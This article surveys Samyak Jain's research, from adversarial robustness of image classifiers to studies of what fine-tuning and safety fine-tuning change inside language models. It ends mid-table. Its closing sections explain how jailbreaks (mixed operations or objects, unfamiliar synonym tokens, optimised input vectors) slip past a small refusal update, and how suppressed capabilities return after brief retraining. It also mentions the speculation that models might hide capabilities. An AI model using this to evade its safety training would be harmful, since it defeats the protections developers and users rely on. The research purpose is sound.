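# Samyak Jain on what fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning change inside models

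## Samyak Jain's career, stated views and earlier work on robust image models

Samyak Jain is a machine-learning researcher and PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how training changes neural networks internally. He is co-first author of an ICLR 2024 study which found that further training of an already capable model mostly adds a small transformation on top of what the model already computes. He is also first author of a NeurIPS 2024 study of how safety training makes a language model refuse requests and why some prompts get past that training. Ekdeep Singh Lubana co-authored both studies, David Krueger only the first, and Puneet Dokania only the second.

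The question behind them matters in practice because developers rely on fine-tuning to make language models safe. If fine-tuning leaves an unwanted ability in place, that ability may come back.

### Career

Jain took a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) Varanasi from 2018 to 2023. According to his CV, he was also a research intern in Venkatesh Babu's vision laboratory at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore from May 2020 to May 2023. Sravanti Addepalli co-authored all four of his papers from that laboratory. From May to October 2023 he worked on the ICLR study in David Krueger's AI safety group at the University of Cambridge. He then worked with Puneet Dokania at Five AI, a British self-driving company, and with the Torr Vision Group at Oxford until June 2024. The NeurIPS study dates from this period. He joined Microsoft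 Research India in July 2024.

Jain then went to Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's *Samyak Jain* profile lists the computer-security researcher Dawn Song and the AI researcher Stuart Russell as his advisors. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, also funds doctoral students, and its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists Jain in the class of 2025.

Several researchers are named Samyak Jain. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 2025 papers on synthetic images of children's faces, graph condensation and financial question answering on one *Samyak Jain* page, so a recent paper under that name isn't necessarily by the Jain discussed here. The publication list on his homepage predates his time at Berkeley and ends with the 2024 papers.

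### Pretraining, fine-tuning and jailbreaks

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using a grid of stored numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The weights are the same for every input, but the list a layer produces, called an activation, depends on the input.

Training sets a network's weights. The training program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the output was. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A low learning rate tends to keep the weights close to where they started, which is one reason to suspect that late training at a low rate leaves much of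 the earlier model intact.

Developers usually train models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. A language model does this by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, usually at a lower learning rate. Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. A jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction.

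### Stated views

Jain described his main worry in an earlier Future of Life Institute profile, *Samyak Jain*, from his time at Microsoft. He wrote that researchers do not understand the mechanisms behind current models' capabilities, and that language models show some capabilities only in very specific situations, so it is hard to tell whether a model has a given capability. He added that future systems could learn dangerous capabilities while hiding them in normal use: "This could prove fatal for the society and we could lose control."

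An ability that appears only under unusual prompts is a measurement problem even if the model has no aims. The claim that a system might conceal what it can do needs more support. In the profile, this is only a possibility, with no evidence that any existing system does it.

The same profile presents it as settled that fine-tuning is not enough to make current language models safe. Jain aimed to explain why by finding out what safety fine-tuning changes and how jailbreaks bypass it. In describing his results, his homepage says that fine-tuning leads to "minimal transformations" of a pretrained model's capabilities, while his CV makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning is "unable to alter the model mechanistically". The CV's claim is about what fine-tuning can do in general, so it would need much more evidence.

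The homepage describes Jain's method as forming hypotheses in toy setups, then testing them at scale. Toy setups are useful because the researcher knows the right answer, but that answer may not transfer. The later profile explains the motivation for this work as Jain's belief that understanding generalisation (how a network comes to behave well on inputs it did not train on) is critical for designing models aligned with human values.

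### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Jain's first papers studied image classifiers and a particular way of making them fail. The papers report results on small image datasets and are now part of the field's history.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. For a photograph, the attacker can usually change each colour value by no more than a fixed bound, ε. The standard bound for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, which is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 and too small a change for people to see. The attacker also uses a gradient, but this one describes how the loss changes with each pixel, and the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times, bringing the image back within the bound whenever a step takes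 it outside.

Adversarial training turns the attack into training data. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the loss and δ the alteration. The maximum is the attack; the minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. Researchers then report clean accuracy, on untouched images, and robust accuracy, on attacked ones. Note that robust accuracy depends on the attack. A weak attack gives a high score to a model that a better attack would break.

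The formula assumes that y is still the right answer after the alteration. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that this assumption fails at larger bounds. In their example, an attack with ε = 16/255 makes a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, but training still treats "frog" as the correct answer. The training objective then conflicts with itself, which lowers accuracy. Doubling the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the clean accuracy of standard PGD training from 81.12% to 64.93%. With TRADES, another common method, it also cut robust accuracy at the larger bound from 19.27% to 10.10% under one strong attack. Their method treats altered images differently depending on whether a person would still give the original label. Where the alteration probably changes the label, the training target is a blend of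 the model's predictions for the clean image and for a more heavily altered one.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022), a second paper from that year, studied augmentation, the practice of randomly transforming training images to add variety. Strong augmentations, which change colour, contrast and sharpness, help ordinary training but had not helped adversarial training. Addepalli, Jain and Babu attributed this to the difference between heavily transformed images and the plain ones in the test set. To address it, they modified batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using their average and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. They kept one set of these numbers for weak augmentations (padding, cropping, flipping) and another for strong ones, shared all the other weights, and used the weak set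 at test time. With three strong augmentations per image, robust accuracy was 51.81% with separate sets and 43.57% with a single shared set.

With two strong augmentations, the method reached 85.99% clean accuracy and 51.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.47% and 49.87% for the main baseline. A weight-averaged version of that baseline, trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 110, reached 81.99% and 51.45%, so the method's improvement over this version is almost entirely in clean accuracy.

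### When a model looks more robust than it is

Of Jain's robustness papers, *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) is the closest to Jain's later concerns. It examines an error in measuring the robustness of image classifiers built from attention blocks, which language models also use. Each block scores how relevant every part of the image is to every other part, then turns the scores into proportions with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the top score exceeds the rest by Δ, each of the others gets a share of roughly e to the power −Δ, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once Δ passes about 100. Jain and Dutta found gaps in the hundreds in the last block of a standard vision transformer. Where the share rounds to zero, so does the gradient through it, and an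 attack that follows gradients loses part of the signal. This effect, called gradient masking, weakens the attack without making the model any harder to fool.

To fix this, Jain and Dutta shrank the scores before the softmax, using a separate scaling factor for each block, and then ran the attack. A vision transformer trained adversarially with PGD scored 59.12% on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack. Its score fell to 54.24% under the same attack with rescaling, and to 53.14% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that takes much more compute. Jain and Dutta then also applied the rescaling at intervals during training. The new model scored slightly lower than the first under plain PGD (58.12%) but higher under AutoAttack (56.61%), so ranking the two by plain PGD would have favored the less robust model.

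It is less certain how much of this comes from rounding. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) had already linked weak attacks on vision transformers to softmax, observing that much less gradient flows through the attention weights than through the other route in the block. A softmax with one dominant score has a tiny gradient even in exact arithmetic. Shrinking the scores fixes both this and the rounding error, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. It also alters the model slightly (clean accuracy moved from 87.43% to 87.31% in one comparison), so the before-and-after figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, numerical error can mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reported gradients of exactly zero in convolutional networks trained on images from voting ballots, and traced them to floating-point instability.

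Adversarial training of vision transformers is still an open research topic. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) describes most robustness studies as biased towards older convolutional designs and proposes a new two-stage training method.

### DART: training copies apart and averaging them

A classifier can also fail without an attacker. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the classifier may learn to use grass to identify cows and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general is called a spurious correlation. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and these are often spurious. Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) proposed Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training (*DART*), a procedure meant to slow the learning of spurious patterns. For CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100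 classes, it runs as follows.

1. Train one network for the first 300 of 600 passes through the data. Each image gets one of three augmentations at random: AutoAugment (mostly changes of colour and geometry), Cutout (which blanks out a patch) or Cutmix (which pastes in a patch of another image).
2. Make three copies and train each on a single augmentation, with a third of the data volume per copy.
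3. After 50 passes, average the copies weight by weight: θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/3.
4. Restart all three copies from θ, and repeat until training ends.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, since a point halfway between two good settings need not be good. It works here because the copies share their early training. Earlier research had found that such networks often lie in the same basin, a region where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The shared first phase puts the copies in one basin, and frequent averaging keeps them there. When Jain and colleagues cut the shared phase to 50 passes, kept the learning rate high and waited until pass 500 to average the copies, accuracy fell to zero.

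On CIFAR-100, a large convolutional network reached 84.20% accuracy with the best single augmentation. Training one ordinary network on a mix of all three augmentations gave 85.57%, and DART gave 86.46%, so more than half of the improvement came from mixing. On CIFAR-10, mixing gave 97.69% and DART 97.96%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, DART improved on mixing by only 0.14 points.

The harder test was DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model trains on several kinds of image (photographs and sketches, say) and is then tested on a kind it has not seen. The researchers started with copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained most copies on one kind of image each, and one more on the mixture. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the unseen kind. SWAD is an earlier method that averages weights from successive points in a single training run.

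| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary training + DART | 78.5 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 66.1 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD + DART | 80.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 67.9 |

DART beats ordinary training by 2.8 points on average, a large margin for this benchmark. It does not beat SWAD on its own, but combining the two gives the best result. This suggests that averaging across different copies of the model helps beyond averaging along a single training run.

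To explain what it adds, the paper uses a simplified mathematical model from earlier work by Shen and colleagues. Each image has two patches, one containing a real feature, which points in a fixed direction for its class, and the other containing random noise. Under ordinary training, the network learns the common features, then memorises the noise in images whose features are too rare. Augmentation helps the network learn the features. Rarer features take longer to learn, and augmentations that convert one feature into another even out their frequencies, so the rarest feature no longer delays the whole process.

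The weights of each copy are a sum of features and memorised noise, and averaging the copies reduces the noise. Features that the copies share point the same way, so they remain after averaging. If the noise in each of m copies is independent, it partly cancels, and its variance falls by a factor of m. Jain and colleagues derive that learning a noise patch then takes m times as long. Averaging partway through training and restarting from the result delays this learning further, by a factor of at least about σ₀n/σ, where n is the number of training images, σ₀ the spread of the initial weights and σ the scale of the noise. They expect this factor to exceed 1 in practice. Averaging weights from successive moments of a single run gives no such benefit, because they contain nearly the same noise.

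The weak point is the step from noise to spurious correlations. Noise in this model is specific to one image, but grass appears behind cows in thousands. If every copy trains on cows on grass, they all learn the grass, and averaging them doesn't remove it. According to the paper, a spurious feature is a combination of the two kinds of patch, and its learning time follows from the same results. This seems right only to the extent that the copies learn *different* shortcuts. That is plausible on DomainBed, where most copies specialise in one kind of image, but less so when the copies share a dataset and differ in augmentation.

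The experimental support is also indirect. With longer training, the mixed baseline's accuracy began to fall after 300 passes while DART's held up or rose, as one would expect if DART delays memorising noise. But DART also gained about 0.9 points on average when all the copies used the same augmentation. The researchers attribute this to the random order of training examples, which would still make the copies differ. Some of the benefit may come from averaging itself.

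### What carried over to the work on fine-tuning

Jain's early papers already used toy setups. In the one in the paper on large alterations, a single feature predicts the label strongly and many others predict it weakly. Attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit the weak features, but attacks on a robust one have to target the strong feature, which is why they change what a person sees. In that paper and in DART, the toy model came from other researchers and served to justify a training method, whereas in the fine-tuning studies toy setups are the main research tool.

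Spurious correlations also reappear in the fine-tuning work, where the experimenters deliberately plant them in the data. And a vision transformer that looks robust because the attack is weak clearly resembles a language model that looks safe because nobody has found the right prompt. But the likeness is easy to overstate. Jain's homepage presents the robustness and fine-tuning work as separate phases, under different mentors, and the vision transformer paper appeared in the same year as both fine-tuning studies, so it can hardly have been their starting point. The image papers also judged a model almost entirely by its accuracy, whereas from Cambridge onwards Jain and his co-authors looked for the change inside the network.

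## What fine-tuning changed in models with known capabilities

When a model seems to lose a capability after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have deleted the capability, left it in place but altered its output, or strengthened a different capability that the model now uses instead. These cases can produce the same behavior. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tried to tell them apart by looking inside small models, most of which had capabilities the researchers had chosen.

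Jain, Robert Kirk and Ekdeep Singh Lubana are co-first authors. According to the paper's contributions statement, Lubana conceived the direction and developed the hypotheses, with input from Kirk. Jain and Lubana designed the first versions of the two artificial setups and devised the pruning and reverse fine-tuning analyses. Jain led the experiments, except those on children's stories, which Kirk proposed and ran. David Krueger was the main senior advisor. A workshop version, *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (2023), already contained the main claims.

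### Capability, relevance and wrapper

The paper splits each input x into two parts: xᵢ, which identifies the task ("count the a's"), and x_d, the data to work on (a string of letters). A capability C is a function f_C from the data to the correct answer. A model M with L layers possesses C if, for every input x that names the task, there is some layer l ≤ L where

Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Here Read_l is a linear layer that the researchers train to read the answer from the activations at layer l.

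Under this definition, a model can have a capability without showing it. It might compute the right count halfway through and then output something else. The definition also ties a capability to a range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it perfectly.

Relevance describes how far an old capability C helps with a new task. Suppose fine-tuning can turn f_C into g ∘ f_C (apply f_C, then g), and that this gives the right answer on all the fine-tuning data. If it also gives the right answer on every other input the new task covers, C is strongly relevant. Otherwise C is weakly relevant, and g works only because of a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data. In weakly relevant cases, the researchers could often find specific neurons or layers in the later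 half of the model that seemed to carry out g, which they call a wrapper.

### Three kinds of model

The first testbed involves no pretraining. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts the a's in a string, so they knew exactly how the model worked before they fine-tuned it. However, Lindner and colleagues describe such models as ones that training could in principle produce but that are not necessarily realistic. Most of the weights are zero, and Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to keep fine-tuning stable.

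For models that learn their capabilities, the researchers followed Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) and generated text with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules for replacing symbols. The generator starts with one symbol and applies randomly chosen rules until only letters remain. They trained a transformer with about 3 million weights on strings of 250 letters. It learned five kinds of task, such as counting a letter in the last 40 positions or finding where it occurs for the sixth time. Each string began with special tokens (the units of text a model reads) that specified the task and the letter. This setup let the researchers control how often each task came up in pretraining.

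The third testbed is closer to ordinary language. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a child of three or four would know. In one version of the dataset, instructions precede each story, such as words to include or a feature like a plot twist. Kirk pretrained models with 91 million weights on this version, and they learned to write coherent stories that followed the instructions. Nobody knows how these models produce a twist, so experiments on them can only show whether the pattern from the artificial setups recurs.

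### The counting shortcut

The main experiment takes a model that can count a's and fine-tunes it to count b's. In the simplest version, every fine-tuning string has exactly one more b than a. The model could learn to count b's, or it could use a shortcut and keep counting a's, then add 1. Both methods give 10 for a string with 9 a's and 10 b's, but for a string with 4 a's and 10 b's, the shortcut gives 5 instead of 10. Here f_C is counting a's, g is adding 1, and counting a's is only weakly relevant to the new task.

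Whether a model takes the shortcut depends partly on how often it counted b's in pretraining. The researchers had the model count b's in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the pretraining counting examples. The pretrained model counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time when this share was 0.1%, and 99.9% of the time when it was 10% or 30%. They also varied how many of the fine-tuning strings followed the one-more-b pattern. The table shows the percentage of strings *without* the pattern in which the model counted b's correctly, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at the medium learning rate, a tenth of the average pretraining rate.

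| Fine-tuning strings with the pattern | b in 0.1% of pretraining examples | b in 10% | b in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 98.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 80% | 85.7 | 99.4 | 100 |
| All | 0 | 3.6 | 19.6 |

A model that already counts b's keeps counting them as long as some strings break the pattern. The effect is much larger at the small learning rate, which is a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At that rate, with the pattern in 80% of strings, accuracy was 8.9% if b had been rare in pretraining and 99.3% if it had made up 10% of the examples.

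Practice in pretraining protects much less when every string follows the pattern. The model that had seen b most often still scored 90.1% after 1,000 steps, but only 19.6% after 10,000. It gradually switched to the shortcut even though its original method gave the right answers, presumably because nothing in the data penalised the change.

Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the old task, counting a's. At the small learning rate, with b rare and the pattern in every string, accuracy fell from 100% to 2.3%. The model could have lost the capability, but a wrapper would also produce this drop, because a model that counts a's perfectly and then adds 1 gets every answer wrong.

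### Searching for the old count

To test whether the model could still count a's, the researchers pruned the network, setting some of its weights to zero. Removing a weight w changes the loss by roughly −w times its gradient. They used this estimate, with the loss on the *old* task, to find and remove the neurons whose removal should lower that loss most. In models fine-tuned at the small rate, with b rare in pretraining, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count a's, but accuracy at counting b's fell. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points.

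This search uses the right answers to the old task, so it might just find neurons whose removal happens to help. But at higher learning rates, the search succeeded only in models fine-tuned on strings with the pattern, as the wrapper explanation predicts. The pruned compiled model also still gave a range of counts, so it had not merely switched to one common answer.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are linear layers that test whether a model's activations contain given information. In most cases, a probe could read the number of a's about as accurately from the fine-tuned model as from the pretrained one. Accuracy dropped only at the medium rate in models that had rarely seen b.

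As Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe shows that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the problem with artificial data. Models encoded properties they did not need for their task, and probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise. Barez, Wu and colleagues still urge care over what the presence of information allows one to conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The distinction matters here because the paper defines a capability by what a linear layer can read, and a model could meet that definition with a count that none of its later layers use. Pruning is better evidence because it changes the model's own answers.

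Reverse fine-tuning (reFT) trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again. Jain and colleagues argue that if the old behaviour returns within a few steps, fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the capability. They base this on work such as *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019), which linked fast adaptation to the right internal structure because, when knowledge is divided up properly, a change in the task affects only one or a few parts.

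The comparison model, which learned to count b's in pretraining and then had to learn to count a's, took 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy and did so only at the medium rate. Reverse fine-tuning restored the counting of a's in 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of b's, which made a strongly relevant capability available. It took about 3,000 steps when only a weakly relevant capability was available.

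So revival was slowest in the case the wrapper idea was meant to explain, where it took about two thirds as long as the comparison model needed. This still suggests something useful survived, especially as revival also worked at the small rate. But the abstract's description of a model reusing an old capability "after only a few gradient steps" fits the strongly relevant case much better.

The abstract also warns that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on a seemingly unrelated task. The revival experiments do not test this, because they involve training the model on the old task itself.

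### When the capability did disappear

The compiled models show most directly what fine-tuning did, because the researchers could track their attention, meaning how much each position in a string draws on the others. In the original compiled model, every position draws on the a's, and this was still true after fine-tuning at the small learning rate. At the medium rate, with no pattern to exploit, the model began attending to b's as well. When every string contained the pattern, it kept attending to a's and hardly attended to b's.

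With a large learning rate, however, fine-tuning can delete a capability. In the appendices, Jain and colleagues report that at ten times the medium rate, the compiled model counted b's with 100% accuracy without the pattern, but fine-tuning had damaged the old mechanism and reverse fine-tuning could not restore it.

The learning rate at which fine-tuning damages a mechanism depends on the capability. A second compiled program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the right one. The small learning rate that had left the counting mechanism in place distorted the sorting step, and only a rate ten times lower preserved it. The models trained on PCFG text were more robust. Their ability to count a's came back even after fine-tuning at the large rate used for those models.

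The finding that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities holds for fine-tuning at low learning rates, which the paper says are often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining rate. Such low rates are common practice, but they also make large changes less likely.

### Wrong answers and alternative tokens

In most of the counting experiments, the old capability disappeared as a side effect of learning something else. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability would train against it directly. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this by training the PCFG model to output the number of b's when the input asked for the number of a's. They then trained it to give correct answers again. It recovered about as quickly as models from the standard procedure, and faster than a model trained from scratch or the one that had previously counted only b's. Probes could still read the number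 of a's.

Another appendix experiment imitates a jailbreak. The researchers gave the model three tokens that all mean "count". In pretraining, one appeared with a, b and c, while the other two appeared only with a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's, using only the first token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when prompted with the first token. It counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the other two, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. Probes found the number of a's in the middle layers even when the model answered wrongly with the first token.

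This shows how training against one way of asking can leave another way working, but the researchers suggest that the model must first have learned in pretraining to treat the tokens differently. If it had hardly ever seen b, it treated all three tokens much the same, and the alternatives no longer worked perfectly. The experiment is simpler than a real jailbreak, since the model never learned to refuse anything and the alternative tokens were tied to the old task from the start.

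### Stories with twists

Kirk tested deletion more directly with the story models, using three procedures to fine-tune them to stop writing plot twists. Filtering removes every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data. Randomisation also adds the instruction "twist" to stories that have none, which teaches the model to ignore the request. Mix and match filters the data and then replaces the instruction "foreshadowing" with "twist", so that a request for a twist is paired with a story that has foreshadowing instead.

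In reverse fine-tuning, the models then trained on stories that all had twists. The control was a model pretrained on data with no twists. The table shows how many generated stories had a twist after a given number of steps, as judged by a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned to recognise twists. This classifier was right on 92% of test stories.

| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
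| Filtering, medium rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation, medium rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, medium rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, small rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation, small rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, small rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control (no twists in pretraining) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After filtering at the medium rate, the share of stories with twists rose from 44% to 81% in 30 steps. The control rose from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. But filtering had never removed the behaviour. The appendix describes the scores as falling close to 0 under most procedures, but in the table they are between 12% and 69% before any revival.

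The comparison is fairer for randomisation, because those models started at 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller and the figures are noisy. For example, mix and match at the medium rate falls from 88% to 50%, then rises to 75%. All but one of the percentages match multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, although the paper doesn't give the number. If so, 56% and 31% correspond to nine stories and five stories.

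The loss on stories with twists is more reliable evidence, since it doesn't depend on the classifier or on a handful of generated stories. In the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also showed that fine-tuning had removed very little of the information about whether a story contained a twist. Recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so the probes alone would not show that the models could still write them. Together, the loss and the probes make it likely that much of the capability survived in these models, though they are tiny compared with the language models that companies deploy.

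## How safety fine-tuning produces refusals and why jailbreaks get past it

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models to refuse requests, which the ICLR study did not do, and then examined how the models' weights and activations had changed. They concluded that safety fine-tuning adds a small update to the weights that pushes the activations for unsafe inputs in a new direction, and that jailbreaks succeed when this update has little effect on them.

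### Requests made of an operation and an object

Many requests combine an operation with an object, and often neither alone is enough to tell whether the request is safe. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. Jain and colleagues built artificial requests with the same structure.

The object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a PCFG, as in the ICLR study. Each operation replaces every symbol with another, like a simple cipher, and a request names two operations to apply in turn. The researchers divided the objects into a mostly safe group and a mostly unsafe one, according to which branch of the grammar produced them. Of the ten operations used in safety fine-tuning, two are safe with both groups, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe only with the mostly safe objects. A refusal is a string of one repeated "null" symbol,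 which stands in for the stock phrases chatbots use to decline.

The model was a transformer with about 3 million weights in six blocks. It first learned the grammar and then the operations. This imitates pretraining followed by instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns to follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning came last, at a tenth (medium) or a hundredth (small) of the peak pretraining rate. The researchers compared three methods:

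- Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model only on preferred responses, meaning correct answers to safe requests and nulls for unsafe ones.
- Unlearning also raises the loss on the responses the model should avoid, such as a correct answer to an unsafe request.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred responses more likely relative to the ones to avoid, using the model before safety fine-tuning as the reference point.

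With every method, the model answered at least 98.6% of safe requests correctly and gave nulls for at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

To check the findings on real language models, the researchers compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions. They wrote about 50 by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4.

### Safe and unsafe clusters

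The main measure in the study is whether an input's activation is closer to the average for safe inputs or the average for unsafe ones. For an activation a at some layer, with averages μ_S (safe) and μ_U (unsafe), it is

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. A positive τ means that the input is closer to the safe average.

After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was wider with DPO and unlearning than with supervised fine-tuning, and wider at the medium learning rate than the small one. The Llama chat models also had separate clusters.

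The unsafe cluster became stretched along a single direction, which accounted for about 62% of its variance. The corresponding figure for the safe cluster was 12%. Some of this stretching probably follows from the task, since every unsafe input has the same answer. The researchers measured activations at the point where the model predicts its first output symbol, so the clusters may reflect the response the model is about to give rather than whether it has detected that the request is unsafe.

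### What the safety update does

The safety update, ΔW, is a layer's weights after safety fine-tuning minus its weights before. Jain and colleagues focused on the last two blocks, where the clusters were furthest apart. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. Their main analysis concerns the first matrix.

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple parts:

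ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each part measures how far the input a points along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength σᵢ, and writes it along an output direction uᵢ.

The update's output directions lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old weights could produce. This alone is not surprising, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. The old weights can therefore produce at most 192 independent output directions, and a random direction would on average have three quarters of its squared length outside their range. Better evidence comes from a model that had further instruction training instead of safety training, whose update lay outside that range much less. The researchers also found the pattern in the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and so leaves much less room outside the range of the old weights.

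The input directions show which inputs the update affects. Activations for unsafe inputs pointed along the main directions, while the update had almost no effect on safe inputs.

Jain and colleagues describe this as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights. They mean the *left* null space of the old weights, which consists of the output directions at right angles to everything those weights can produce. Safety fine-tuning moves unsafe inputs in a new direction, which later layers can use to produce a refusal. It doesn't map them to zero, as the usual meaning of "null space" (the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero) would suggest.

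The following two-dimensional example uses invented numbers. Suppose the old weights are [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which keep the first number of an input and discard the second. Suppose ΔW is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which doubles the second number and ignores the first. The new weights are their sum, [[1, 0], [0, 2]].

| Input | Old output | New output | τ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.65 |
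| Unsafe (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 1.6) | −1.65 |
| Disguised unsafe (0.98, 0.2) | (0.98, 0) | (0.98, 0.4) | 0.86 |

The calculation of τ uses the new outputs in the first two rows as the safe and unsafe averages. The update does not move the safe input, but it moves the plain unsafe input far in a direction the old weights could not produce. It moves the disguised input only slightly, so that input stays much closer to the safe one.

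### Sensitivity to small changes

Jain and colleagues also measured the model's local sensitivity, which is how much its highest output score changes when the input changes slightly. They calculated it as the size of the gradient of that score with respect to the input. Safety fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and increased it for safe ones, and the reduction was larger with DPO and unlearning.

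The lower sensitivity is again likely due to the constant refusal, since the right output stays the same however an unsafe request varies. The researchers argue that this makes attacks harder to craft, but the lower sensitivity could also be gradient masking, as in Jain's work on vision transformers.

### Scaling the update up and down

The findings so far are correlations between a change in the weights and a change in behaviour. To intervene directly, the researchers set the weights to

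W_IT + αΔW,

where W_IT is the weights before safety fine-tuning, and varied α from 0 to 1.5. Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety fine-tuning and setting it to 1 gives the model after. Values above 1 go further than training did.

The clusters moved steadily apart as α rose, both in the artificial model and between Llama-2 7B and its chat version. With supervised fine-tuning, values of α above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of performance on safe requests. DPO and unlearning showed no such improvement. Adding the update from a stronger method to a model with supervised safety fine-tuning also made it more resistant.

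Refusals at α = 1 are expected, because that is the fine-tuned model itself. The results for values above 1 are more informative, because they show that moving further in the direction of the update can make the model safer than training did. However, the intervention scales all of ΔW at once, so it doesn't show that the part in the left null space causes the refusals.

### How jailbreaks got past the update

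The researchers attacked the artificial model in four ways, based on earlier classifications of jailbreaks. One mixes a safe operation with an unsafe one, and another mixes safe and unsafe objects. Both imitate prompts that make following instructions conflict with refusing. A third uses an operation symbol that never appeared in safety fine-tuning but means the same as one that did, like a request in a language missing from the safety data. The last adds vectors to the input and optimises them using gradients.

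The table shows how accurately the model carried out the requests, in per cent. For the three attacks shown, this is the success rate.

| Method and learning rate | Plain unsafe request | Mixed operations | Mixed objects | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
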